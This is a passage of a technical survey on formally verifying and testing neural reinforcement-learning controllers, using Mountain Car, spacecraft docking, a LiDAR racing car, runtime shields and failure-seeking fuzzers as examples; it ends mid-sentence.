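A developer who keeps training a deployed policy would normally have to repeat the proof after every update. *SafeAdapt* avoids this by proving the property for all weights in a region around the current ones. Later training may move the weights anywhere in that region, and if an update would take them outside it, the program pulls them back in. The region limits how far the policy can adapt, and loose bounds make the region smaller.

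### Why a correct proof does not prevent a crash

Consider a Mountain Car policy that pushes at full force in the direction of motion, except that it always pushes right at full force once the car is at −1.1 or further left. It satisfies the property at the start of this section as strongly as possible, because the force is 1 throughout the set. The car still hits the wall if it starts to the left of the valley floor, just as it does without the exception. It reaches −1.1 at a speed of at least 0.05:

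| Step | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.100 | −0.050 |
| 1 | −1.146 | −0.046 |
| 2 | −1.188 | −0.042 |
| 3 | −1.2 (wall) | stopped by the wall |

Full braking from −1.1 can stop only a car slower than about 0.03. Every decision in the set is the best one available, but earlier decisions had already made the crash unavoidable. To find where braking has to begin, the developer needs the equations of motion, which a step-wise proof does not use.

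Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher also ran their steering networks in a simulator, so they could compare results for single steps with how the car drove. The networks had learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. The team calculated that a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees would push the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. They then bounded how far fog, night or low sun could move the steering at views along the route, and compared the average of these bounds with the 0.84-degree limit.

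On a highway, the bounds correctly predicted all six informative outcomes, although the 1.85 seconds was fitted to laps on that same highway. With the same value on a second road, they correctly predicted four of six. In the other two cases, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed. The proof allowed the fog or darkness to vary from one view to the next, which never happened in the simulator, and some of those combinations did exceed the limit.

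The results on the second road for one network, trained only in clear conditions, show how a check of single decisions can be too optimistic. In full-strength low sun, the network's average steering error at the recorded views was 0.37 of the limit, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues point to weaker low sun, at 60% strength, where the error reached 1.87 times the limit. But the failed laps were at full strength, so that error cannot have caused them directly. A more likely cause is that small errors moved the car off its usual line, where the camera views differed from the recorded ones. The study did not test this explanation.

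## What can be proved about the controlled system over time?

To prove that the Mountain Car never hits the left wall, a verifier has to follow the car's motion as well as the network's decisions. *Reachability analysis* does this by enclosing all the states the car could be in after one step, then after two, and so on:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the forces that the network can output for the states in that shape.
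3. Apply the equations of motion to all those states and forces, and enclose the results in a new shape.
4. Check the new shape against the property, then repeat from step 2.

If none of the shapes touches the wall, no run from these starting states hits it within the steps covered. Proving that the car arrives is harder, because at some step a whole shape must lie inside the goal region. Cars from different starting states arrive at different times, so the verifier may have to split those states into narrow groups.

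The small actor from earlier sections applies force = tanh(100·v − 5·(x + 0.5)), and the car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. The first force is between −0.46 and 0.46, and after one step the velocity is between −0.0016 and 0.0013. Adding this velocity range to the starting positions gives new positions from −0.6016 to −0.3987, which is wider than the starting range. The true range is narrower than the starting range, from −0.5987 to −0.4016, because cars at the left end move right and cars at the right end move left. The computed ranges also allow a car at −0.6 moving left, which is impossible after one step, but the verifier has to include that car when it bounds the next force.

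### How the error grows

A simpler system shows where this leads. It has one state variable x, the policy is a = −0.5x, and the next state is x + a, so every step halves x. A verifier that keeps separate intervals for x and a loses the link between them. If x lies within ±r, then a lies within ±0.5r, and the verifier can only conclude that their sum lies within ±1.5r:

| Step | True range | Box |
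|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

After ten steps the box is about 59,000 times too wide, even though the bound on the action was exact for every box. Suppose the verifier instead bounds the action by a line with a small error, a = −0.5x ± 0.01. The recursion is then r → 0.5r + 0.01, and the box shrinks towards ±0.02. In general:

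```
next error = L × error + e
```

Here e is the error added at each step, and L is below 1 if the closed loop pulls neighbouring states together and above 1 if it pushes them apart. With e = 0.01, the total error after 50 steps is 0.02 for L = 0.5, 0.5 for L = 1, and 11.6 for L = 1.1. So if two policies have equally large networks, the one that steers neighbouring states onto the same path is easier to verify.

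Practical tools use shapes that preserve some of the links between variables. A *zonotope* is a box-like shape with slanted sides, and a *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. The tools also split the set of starting states into smaller boxes and follow each one separately.

### What the annual contest has solved

ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural controllers. Each benchmark consists of equations of motion, a trained network, a set of starts and a property. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools and 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four of those tools on the same 12 benchmarks and got essentially the same verdicts, some of them faster. No network has more than a thousand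 neurons or five hidden layers. These are some of the 2026 results:

| System | State variables | Hidden units | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Navigating robot, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
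| Navigating robot, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, CORA in 2.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | not stated | 10 s | CORA proved it for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | No tool proved it for all the starts |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. Two tools proved the property for the quadrotor, which has 12, although a third, JuliaReach, could only prove it for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The pole on a cart has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to repeat the steps above 500 times. Tools can also show that a property is false, as three did by finding a starting state from which a simulated airplane leaves its permitted range.

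In the docking problem, the spacecraft must keep its speed below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s per metre of distance from its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this property, the only nonlinear one in the contest. The size of the starting set probably matters too. At the nearest starting positions, 70 m from the target along each axis, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s. An enclosure only 0.007 m/s too wide therefore contains a violation. JuliaReach did prove the property with half the range of starting velocities along each axis, which leaves a margin of about 0.2 m/s.

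The training method greatly affected how long it took to verify the navigating robot. The contest includes two controllers for this robot with the same network shape. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained using whole sets of nearby states instead of single states, so that small changes in the input would have less effect. CORA verified the second, more robust controller about 180 times faster.

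Marzari and colleagues say in their 2026 survey that the field lacks standard benchmarks for properties over many steps. The contest's benchmarks are shared and public, but they only partly fill this gap. Only two of the 12 benchmark descriptions, docking and navigation, mention reinforcement learning. The other controllers mostly imitate a conventional controller. The properties are in a plain text file, with no common format that every tool can read. Sasaki and colleagues call for such a format and for harder problems.

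The tools also don't always solve the same problem. immrax models a network that adjusts its output continuously, while the others model one whose action is held until the next control step. On a single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property and immrax found a violation. Both answers can be correct, because they describe different closed loops. An auditor should check that the control timing in the proof matches the machine's.

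### Certificates for runs of any length

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps. A *certificate* is a function of the state that can cover runs of any length, because its conditions only compare each state with the next one. For safety, engineers use a *barrier certificate* B:

```
B(s) ≤ 0                          for every starting state s
B(s) > 0                          for every unsafe state s
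if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0       where s′ is the next state under the policy
```

A run starts with B at or below zero and can never cross to the unsafe side. For the wall in Mountain Car, B could be the distance the car needs to stop under full braking, minus its distance to the wall. The last condition would then rule out the policy from the previous section, which starts braking at position −1.1 whatever the car's speed.

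A *Lyapunov function* V shows that the system approaches a goal state. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas in one function. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it has to satisfy:

```
V(s) ≤ β                  for every starting state s
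V(s) ≥ α                  for every unsafe state s
V(s) − V(s′) ≥ ε          for every state s outside the goal with V(s) ≤ β
```

In the system that halves x at every step, let the starting states be |x| ≤ 1, the unsafe states |x| ≥ 2 and the goal |x| ≤ 0.1. The function V = |x| works with β = 1 and α = 2. Outside the goal, V falls by at least 0.05 per step, so ε can be 0.05. V starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so the system must reach the goal within 20 steps, though it actually needs at most four.

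The argument requires V to have a lowest possible value, since otherwise it could fall forever without the system reaching the goal. The three conditions do not include this requirement. A companion paper by the same group adds it as a fourth condition and notes that a network computed with finite precision always meets it.

### Docking with a certificate

Mandal and colleagues applied this to a version of the docking task. The state has two position and two velocity dimensions, and the spacecraft has to reach a square 0.7 m wide around its target without breaking the speed limit. Ordinary training had given erratic results across networks with two layers of different sizes. The network with 32 units per layer obeyed the limit in 5% of its 4,000 simulated runs, the one with 64 in all 4,000, and the one with 200 in 92%.

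The team therefore made the proof a goal of training. They reduced the controller to two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and used a second network, with two layers of 30 units, as the certificate. After some initial reinforcement learning, they trained both networks together to satisfy the inequalities at sampled states. They then used a solver to search for states that violated the inequalities, added points near each counterexample to the training data, and repeated the process until the solver found no more counterexamples.

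This basic method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, for starting positions within 1 m of the target along each axis. The team then fixed V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network had to learn only the values in between. This extended the proof to starts within 3 m, but beyond that every attempt timed out after 12 hours.

Chaining controllers helped more, because each new controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region where the previous controller's certificate applies. With five controllers, the proof covered starting positions within 11 m along each axis and took a little over nine hours.

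The result covers both arrival and the speed limit, for runs of any length. However, it applies to five small networks and a rule for switching between them, and it doesn't cover the time between the controller's actions. The original task has starts up to 150 m away. The guarantee of arrival is also very loose. The team used β = 1 and ε = 0.0000001, so if V can fall as low as −10, its value in the goal, the inequalities alone allow 110 million steps. In simulation, the networks with 16 to 64 units per layer took 50 to 60 steps on average.

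### k-induction, and a second proof about docking

A certificate that must improve at every step is often hard to find. In Mountain Car, distance to the goal can't serve as V because the car must first move away from the goal. The car's energy is a better candidate, since a policy that pushes in the direction of motion adds energy. But when the car is almost at rest, it gains almost no energy in a single step.

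To prove by *k-induction* that a bad state never occurs, a solver shows that no run contains one in its first k steps and that another good state always follows k good states in a row. To prove progress, the solver can show that some quantity has improved after k steps, without requiring an improvement at every step. The query contains k copies of the network, so it becomes harder to solve as k grows.

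Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, used this on the docking task. They wanted to show that after k steps, the spacecraft is either closer to its target or slower:

```
|x′| + |y′| < |x| + |y| − ε     or     |vx′| + |vy′| < |vx| + |vy| − ε
```

The sums of absolute values replace ordinary distance and speed because solvers for ReLU networks can handle them exactly. Speed can't fall below zero, so if this property holds in every state, the spacecraft must eventually get closer.

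With the original network of two layers of 256 units, the solver was slow and found counterexamples in many regions for every k the team tried. In one of them, the spacecraft moved steadily away from the target for many steps before turning round. The team then changed the training in several ways:

- They cut the hidden layers to 20 units each and replaced tanh with ReLU.
- They removed the spacecraft's speed and its speed limit from the network's inputs, leaving only positions and velocities.
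- They rewarded reductions in |x| + |y|, the same distance that appears in the property.
- They trained from starts within 5 m instead of 150 m, with a smaller docking region.

After retraining, the spacecraft flew almost straight to the target. The solver proved the property for positions within 25 m and velocities within 0.2 m/s along each axis, once this space had been split into 71 regions. The proofs needed values of k from 1 to 12, and the regions near the target were the hardest.

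This result is weaker than the one the certificate gives. Getting closer once doesn't guarantee docking, and the team left the remaining step, proving that the spacecraft keeps getting closer, to future work. The argument also requires the property to hold in every state, but the solver checked only a bounded region, and the proof doesn't show that the spacecraft stays inside it.

The same team tried reachability analysis on this task without success. In one version, they divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow wherever a spacecraft could move from one cell to another. To prove docking, they needed a graph without cycles, but cycles remained however finely they divided the cells. A cycle in the graph doesn't necessarily mean that a real spacecraft could loop forever, because the arrows into and out of a cell may describe different trajectories.

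The later contest results extend this work in only one way. JuliaReach's partial proof covers a network with 512 hidden units and starting positions about 100 m or more from the target, but it addresses only the speed limit over 40 seconds, not docking.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) also builds the proof into training, using reachability bounds. The method first trains a controller to be provably safe for a few steps, then gradually increases the number of steps. States that violate the safety property, or nearly do, stay in the training set throughout. If one controller can't be proved safe from every starting state, it is kept for the states it does cover and another is trained for the rest. On five driving and drone tasks, the resulting controllers were proved safe for up to about ten times as many steps as those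 from earlier methods.

### A verified controller in a real car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) compared proofs with the behaviour of a real machine. They trained DDPG and TD3 controllers to steer a small racing car round a right-angled turn in a hallway. The controllers' only input came from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. They tried to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, from any start in a strip 20 cm wide.

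A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the team could use only a few, because the verifier has to follow every combination of walls the rays might hit from the car's possible positions. With 21 rays, it verified ten of 12 controllers. With 41, it handled only the smaller of two networks, and two of the 100 slices of the starting strip were unfinished after 24 hours. It failed with 61 rays. The network accounted for about 10% of the computing time, and most of the rest was spent on the car and its sensor.

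The team then drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 controllers, in two versions of a hallway with the same dimensions as the model:

| Controllers | Safe runs, most reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Reflections caused the difference between the hallways. When a surface deflects a ray, the sensor detects nothing there, and the model did not include this effect. One verified DDPG controller crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway. The team reproduced such crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but could not train a controller that worked despite the missing rays.

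Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when few rays go missing. Their figures support the narrower claim that the model describes the covered hallway fairly well. The two unverified controllers did at least as well there as the verified ones, although two are too few for a firm comparison. Failure to verify a controller is also weak evidence that it is unsafe, because the enclosures may have been too wide.

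In the contests since then, tools have become faster and have handled more state variables, but not more sensor inputs. The 2026 networks have at most 12 inputs, fewer than the smallest LiDAR controller has, and none of the benchmarks includes a LiDAR or camera.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but a computer rounds them. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives an example where any rounding error, however small, invalidates the proof. A robot at distance p from a wall can stand still or move towards the wall, and picks a new speed v at least every T seconds. The rule "choose any v ≥ 0 with p − T·v ≥ 0" is provably safe with exact numbers. But if the robot is touching the wall and rounding turns a speed of 0 into 0.000001, it drives into it.

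Stopping earlier doesn't help, because each later rounding error can move the robot a little closer and it has no way to move back. The solution is to let the robot reverse and to leave room for the largest possible error δ:

```
choose v with  p − T·(v + δ) ≥ 0
```

Near the wall, v must now be negative, so the robot backs away.

Teuber and colleagues found a similar flaw in an existing proof for adaptive cruise control. The proof assumed the car could always brake at exactly its maximum rate. After correcting the rule, they proved that a network with 256 ReLU units avoids collisions for runs of any length, even if its output is off by up to 1.0. Checking the network with this error allowed took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.0 minutes for exact numbers. They then generated code for a chip, with a rounding error below 1.0.

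Their method also shows when a proof about single decisions is enough to rule out a crash. A person first uses the equations of motion to prove that following a rule for choosing actions will always keep the system safe. A solver then checks that every output of the network follows the rule. The policy that braked too late in Mountain Car passed a single-decision check because the rule used in that check did not take into account the car's speed further from the wall.

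### Unknown dynamics, cameras and memory

The equations of motion are known exactly for Mountain Car but not for most real machines. Wu and colleagues assume that a known ReLU network describes the dynamics. If engineers fitted that network to recorded data, the proof covers the network rather than the machine itself, and the network's errors need separate bounds.

Allowing for such errors widens the enclosure. Suppose the Mountain Car's engine might be up to 20% stronger or weaker than its nominal 0.0015. Each step at full force then adds an uncertainty of 0.0003 to the velocity. If we ignore gravity, the position after 20 such steps in one direction is uncertain by 0.063 either way, which is more than half the distance between −1.1 and the wall.

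Cameras are harder to model than LiDAR. In the LiDAR study, the length of each ray could be calculated from the positions of the car and the walls. No comparably simple formula gives every pixel of a camera image, which also depends on lighting, dirt and whatever else is in view. Replacing the camera with an image generator limits the proof in the same way as in the taxiing-aircraft problem of the previous section.

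Many controllers also use memory to make up for missing measurements. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network with memory might cope better with lost rays, which might make the car safer. But the contest covers only networks without memory. Memory would also make the proof harder, because a network that carries 64 numbers from one step to the next adds 64 variables to the state that a verifier has to enclose.

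### Runtime shields

A developer who can't prove that a policy is safe can put a *shield* between the policy and the motors. The shield is a small program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would make a crash unavoidable.

Suppose the Mountain Car is at −0.9, moving left at 0.049, and the policy outputs −1. The shield uses the equations of motion to calculate that the car would next be at about −0.948, still moving left at 0.048. From there, even full braking couldn't stop the car before the wall, so the shield outputs 1 instead. Full braking from the current state would stop the car at about −1.18. As long as the car starts in a state from which it can stop, the shield enforces the barrier inequality at every step without anyone having to analyse the network.

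The size of the policy's network therefore doesn't matter. The policy could even use a camera, provided the shield gets reliable measurements of position and velocity from elsewhere. Teuber and colleagues note that the logical conditions in their method were originally used to build such monitors and shields. Wu and colleagues list shielding among methods that give no practical formal guarantee for neural controllers. Part of this disagreement is about what the guarantee covers, since a shield can guarantee the safety of the combined system but not of the network on its own.

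A shield can also fail if its model is inaccurate. If the real engine is 30% weaker than in the model, the car in the example hits the wall despite full braking. Rounding can cause a failure too, if the shield enforces a rule like the robot's original one. A more cautious shield can allow for these errors by intervening earlier, but it may then block the run-up on the left slope that the car needs to reach the goal.

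Shields do not explain the policy either. The car may stay off the wall only because the shield overrides the policy in every run, and the developer still wouldn't know from the shield why the policy keeps steering left. A log of each intervention would at least show where this happens. Each intervention also changes which states come next, so returns and test results from runs without the shield are measurements of a different closed-loop system.

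## How do testers find rare failures?

When a closed loop is too large or too poorly modelled for a proof, testers can run the policy and look for failures. Random starting states are enough if failures are common. But a policy that fails from 56 of every 100,000 random starts has a 57% chance of passing 1,000 random tests in a row, so testers have developed methods that search for failures instead of choosing starts at random.

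### Test cases, oracles and valid failures

A test case usually sets only the starting configuration, such as a position and velocity for Mountain Car or the layout of a car park, and the oracle then checks the run for failure. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) changes only the start because editing the scene mid-run can produce a sequence of states that no real system would go through.

They also argue that an oracle should look for dangerous outcomes rather than odd actions. In a driving simulator, they replaced some of a policy's steering commands with full left or full right. Replacing 1% of the commands in a ten-second drive caused no collisions in 1,000 drives, and replacing half of them caused collisions in only 11.5% of drives. An oracle that flagged every strange command would mostly report harmless ones.

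A failure is *valid* if some other controller could have avoided it. A Mountain Car that starts at position −1.1 and moves left at 0.05 hits the wall whatever the policy does, so that failure is invalid. If the car starts at the same position but moves left at 0.02, it can still stop, so a policy that hits the wall has a fault. The simplest way to show that a failure is valid is to find a controller that passes the same test, but the failure may still be valid if nobody finds one.

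### Fuzzing guided by low returns

*Fuzzing* is an established way to test software by feeding a program random variations of earlier inputs. MDPFuzz applies it to starting states:

1. Run the policy from many random starts. Shift each start slightly, run the policy again, and divide the change in return by the size of the shift. The result is the *sensitivity* of that start.
2. Pick a start from this pool, with a preference for high sensitivity. Change it slightly and run the policy.
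3. If the run fails, record the start. Otherwise, add it to the pool if its return was lower than that of the start it came from, or if the run passed through unfamiliar states.

The pool gradually fills with starting states from which the policy does badly. Pang and colleagues found 598 failures this way across five models, with 12 hours of testing.

Mazouni and Gotlieb's *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) found serious bugs in MDPFuzz's original code. In one task, the code filled the pool with the final states of runs instead of their starting states. Mazouni and Gotlieb rebuilt the method and tried it on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each. Without the rule about unfamiliar states, the fuzzer found at least as many failures in every task and usually took less than half the time.

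Both versions beat random testing in six tasks and tied with it in the seventh, Lunar Lander, where only about 0.5% of starts failed. A check of four million evenly spaced starts showed that the failures were unevenly spread, so a guided search should have had an advantage. This is only one task, but it suggests that methods that beat random testing when failures are common may not do so when policies rarely fail.

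### Tests that begin next to danger

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, start their tests in *boundary states*, where a safe outcome is still possible but at least one action can make failure unavoidable. They find these states by searching for a sequence of actions that completes a level of the video game Super Mario. When the search reaches a dead end, it goes back to an earlier state and tries another action. The boundary states are the ones where it has to try another action.

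Testers run each test by replaying the recorded actions up to a point near a boundary state and then giving control to the policy. In the basic set of tests, trained policies failed between 10% and about 38% of the time, depending on which moves they could choose from.

In Mountain Car, if the danger is hitting the wall, a car at position −1.1 moving left at a speed just under 0.03 is close to such a boundary. Starting there tests the policy's braking. But the search tries every action in each state, which is practical with a few discrete actions and impossible with a real-valued force. A tester would have to pick a few forces to try and might miss part of the boundary. The replayed actions can also take the car to states that the policy would never reach on its own.

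### Using failures from training

A policy fails many times while it learns, and testers can use a log of those failures to decide where to look. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) use such a log in a tool called Indago. They discard the earliest episodes, in which the policy failed almost everywhere, and train a classifier on the rest to predict whether the policy will fail from a given starting configuration. Indago then changes configurations step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure, and runs the policy only on those where that chance is highest.

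They tested a SAC policy that drives from camera images and two policies trained with TQC, a relative of SAC that uses distributional critics. One of these parks a car, and the other controls Humanoid. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests:

| Search | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction among many random starts | 13 | 1 | 5 |
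| Indago, improving one start at a time | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, combining and changing many starts | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Both Indago rows begin the search from failures in the log. The classifiers were useful, though not very accurate. On held-out training data for parking, only 24% of the starts that the classifier marked as failures were real failures.

The number of failures found can be misleading. Of the two Indago searches in parking, one found 27 failures, mostly from the same kind of starting configuration, and the other found 13 from several kinds. Rerunning the logged failures exposed 31 failures in parking, more than either search, but only one on Humanoid.

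To check that the failures were valid, Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on all the failing configurations. The policies learned to handle them, so the failures were avoidable. This check does not show whether the retrained policies still passed everything they had passed before.

### An adversary that disturbs the run

A tester can also disturb the system throughout the run. In *adaptive stress testing*, an early example, a program controls the pedestrians around a simulated car and the noise in the car's measurements, and searches for the most likely collisions. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden object that the pedestrians were at fault in most of the collisions found this way, which limits what testers can learn from them about the car's controller.

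In one study, an adversary learned to drive the car in front of the policy under test, which tried to stay two seconds behind. The adversary earned more reward as the gap shrank, but it had to stay within a set speed range and could not brake harder than 6 m/s².

These limits leave a good follower enough room. Suppose both cars are travelling at the maximum allowed speed of 35 m/s on the most slippery road in the tests, where they can brake at no more than about 3.9 m/s². If the front car brakes as hard as it can to the minimum allowed speed of 12 m/s, a follower that brakes immediately loses only about 23 m of its 70 m gap.

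Two driving policies, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, each completed ten hours of ordinary simulated driving without a collision. The imitation policy seemed safer in these tests because it never came closer than 24 m to the car in front, while the other came within 8 m. But when adversaries tested each policy in 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes, they caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation policy and 16 with the reinforcement learning policy.

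The collisions showed that the imitation policy kept accelerating whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was braking. Each adversary tended to learn one way of causing collisions, which varied between training runs, so one adversary's failure to cause a collision is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

### Starting with the hardest cases

A search guided by returns needs the returns to vary. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published in July 2026, point out that a well-trained policy earns high returns almost everywhere. Their method, *prior random testing*, uses knowledge of the task instead:

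1. For each variable in the starting configuration, choose the value that should make the task hardest.
2. Find the variable with the widest gap between the values tested so far, and choose a new value in that gap.
3. Keep only the earlier tests that are close to the new value, and repeat step 2 for the remaining variables.

The method chooses test values far from those already tried, which favours the ends of each range. If a variable runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next value is at or near 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The middle of the widest inner gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its neighbours. Favouring the ends suits Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, because extreme starts are the hardest to recover from. In Mountain Car, the team expected the hardest start to be a car at rest near −0.5, so the method swaps the ends of each range with the middle.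 It does not use the results of earlier runs.

Lin and colleagues trained a policy for each of four tasks, retraining it until it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. In Humanoid, a test changes each of the robot's 47 starting positions and velocities by up to 0.01, and the robot has to stay upright for 1,000 steps. They checked that the hardest starts were solvable. For the other three tasks, they also published controllers that pass the tests the policies failed.

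They compared prior random testing with random testing and four other methods. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzzers, QD searches for low returns and varied behaviour, and G-Model trains a neural network to generate tests. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions:

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
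| Prior random testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

In Cart Pole, every passing run earns exactly 500, so the return doesn't show how close a run came to failing. The three methods that use returns did much worse than random testing there. The two fuzzers probably did poorly because they began with 2,000 passing starts and made small changes to them, which usually produces more passing starts. In Lunar Lander, many safe starts near the middle of the range earned low returns, which drew the search away from the real failures.

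Mountain Car is the exception. Its failures were among starting states with low returns, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. It still took 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 for prior random testing, because it does more computation per test.

The average of 96 tests also cannot include the 2,000 passing runs that MDPFuzz used as preparation. Including them would raise the average to about 2,100, close to that of random testing. At this failure rate, 2,000 random starts would include at least one failure about two-thirds of the time, so a tester would often find the first failure during this preparation.

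The averages make the Humanoid results look more certain than they are. Prior random testing beat random testing by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.01), but its leads over CureFuzz (p = 0.21) and QD (p = 0.17) could be due to chance. With random testing, the number of tests to the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so even a mean over 20 repetitions is uncertain by roughly a fifth. Prior random testing was more consistent, with a worst case of 1,461 tests, compared with 3,069 for random testing and almost 8,000 for QD.

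### Why the Mountain Car failures were near −0.3

In Mountain Car, the failures clustered around starts at rest near −0.3, not near −0.5 as guessed. The policy may have got stuck at −0.309, as the readable surrogate for Mountain Car can, because full force to the right exactly balances gravity there. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The position may also help settle whether the paper used the continuous or discrete-action versions of Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. The paper says they were continuous, but it describes three possible pushes for the car and four engine commands for the lander. The reward of −1 per step and the 200-step limit it describes also belong to the three-action version of Mountain Car. However, the team trained the policies with DDPG, TD3, SAC and TQC, which are built for real-valued actions.

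The engine is weaker in the three-action version. It adds 0.001 to the velocity per step instead of 0.0015, so it would balance gravity at about −0.386. Failures near −0.3 fit the continuous version better. This and the choice of algorithms make continuous actions more likely, but neither is conclusive.

### Clustered and scattered failures

A *failure region* is a connected part of the test space in which the policy fails. To map such regions, Lin and colleagues ran up to 100,000 tests on policies trained with different algorithms. They used SAC, TD3 and PPO for Lunar Lander; DDPG, TQC and TRPO for Mountain Car; and three other policies for Cart Pole. They found clusters of failures where they expected the task to be hardest, and policies trained with different algorithms for the same task shared these clusters. They also found isolated failures elsewhere.

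Humanoid was left out because its test space is too large to map. Testing every combination of just two values for each of its 47 variables would take about 140 trillion tests.

An isolated failure on such a map may still belong to a region of failures. With 100,000 evenly spread tests, a task with two variables gets about 316 values per variable, but Cart Pole, which has four, gets only about 18. A region in Cart Pole could therefore cover a twentieth of each variable's range and still appear as a single point. The tester can check by running more tests near the isolated failure.

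When failures cluster in a region, the developer can add more training starts from it, have a backup controller take over there, or prevent the machine from starting there. For a region with many variables, a written rule is more useful than a plot. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* investigates how to extract rules that describe failing runs, using policies that choose from a short list of actions. If a cluster appears under several algorithms, switching algorithms is unlikely to remove it, and the cause may lie in the training starts or the reward.

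Scattered failures are harder to repair because training on one failing start may fix only that start, and there is no single region of starts to exclude. If the failures come from small differences that grow over a run, training the policy to be robust to small changes is more promising than correcting failing starts one at a time. A shield can also help, because the developer does not need to know in advance which starts fail.

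The repairs reported so far add new training examples. Pang and colleagues removed 79% of the crashes they had found without making the models less accurate. Tappler and Pferscher (2024) use fuzzing to find safe ways through a dangerous situation and train the policy on these demonstrations. A retrained policy needs new tests, both inside and outside the old failure regions.

### Do simulated failures happen on the real machine?

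All the tests described above ran in simulators. A valid failure shows that the policy does badly in a simulated situation that another controller could handle, but not that the real machine will ever get into that situation. In the standard Mountain Car task, for example, the car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, while Lin and colleagues tested positions from −1 to 0 and velocities up to 0.05 in either direction. A failure at −0.3 matters if an operator might start the car there, or if the car might come to rest there during a run.

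The real machine may also respond differently from the simulator. If the real engine is 10% stronger, the point where full force balances gravity moves from −0.309 to about −0.283, and failures caused by that balance would probably move with it. The real car might then succeed from the exact start that failed in simulation but fail from one a few hundredths away, so the tester should try a range of starts around each simulated failure before dismissing the failure.

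A wide failure region is more likely than an isolated failure to remain after such a shift. Nobody can set a real robot's 47 joint positions and velocities exactly, so a single failing combination may be impossible to reproduce. But if scattered failures make up 0.1% of all starts, the real robot may still fail about that often, from different starts each time.

Random effects raise a similar problem. Lin and colleagues ran every test with the same random seed, which makes failures repeatable but may tie some of them to one sequence of disturbances. On Humanoid and the driving task, Biagiola and Tonella ran each configuration ten times and counted it as a failure only if more than half of the runs failed. Their count therefore leaves out a configuration that makes the humanoid fall in four of the ten runs.

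Before using the real machine, a tester can rerun each failure case in simulation with different masses, engine strengths, delays and sensor noise. Failures that persist across plausible values are the best candidates for a physical test, at low speed or with the robot on a safety line.

This procedure still misses causes that the simulator leaves out altogether, such as the reflections that made the small racing car with LiDAR crash.

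## What does a clean test record show?

Suppose a tester runs a policy from 1,000 random starts and it passes every time. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To see which failure rates fit the record, the tester finds the p at which a clean record has a 5% chance:

```
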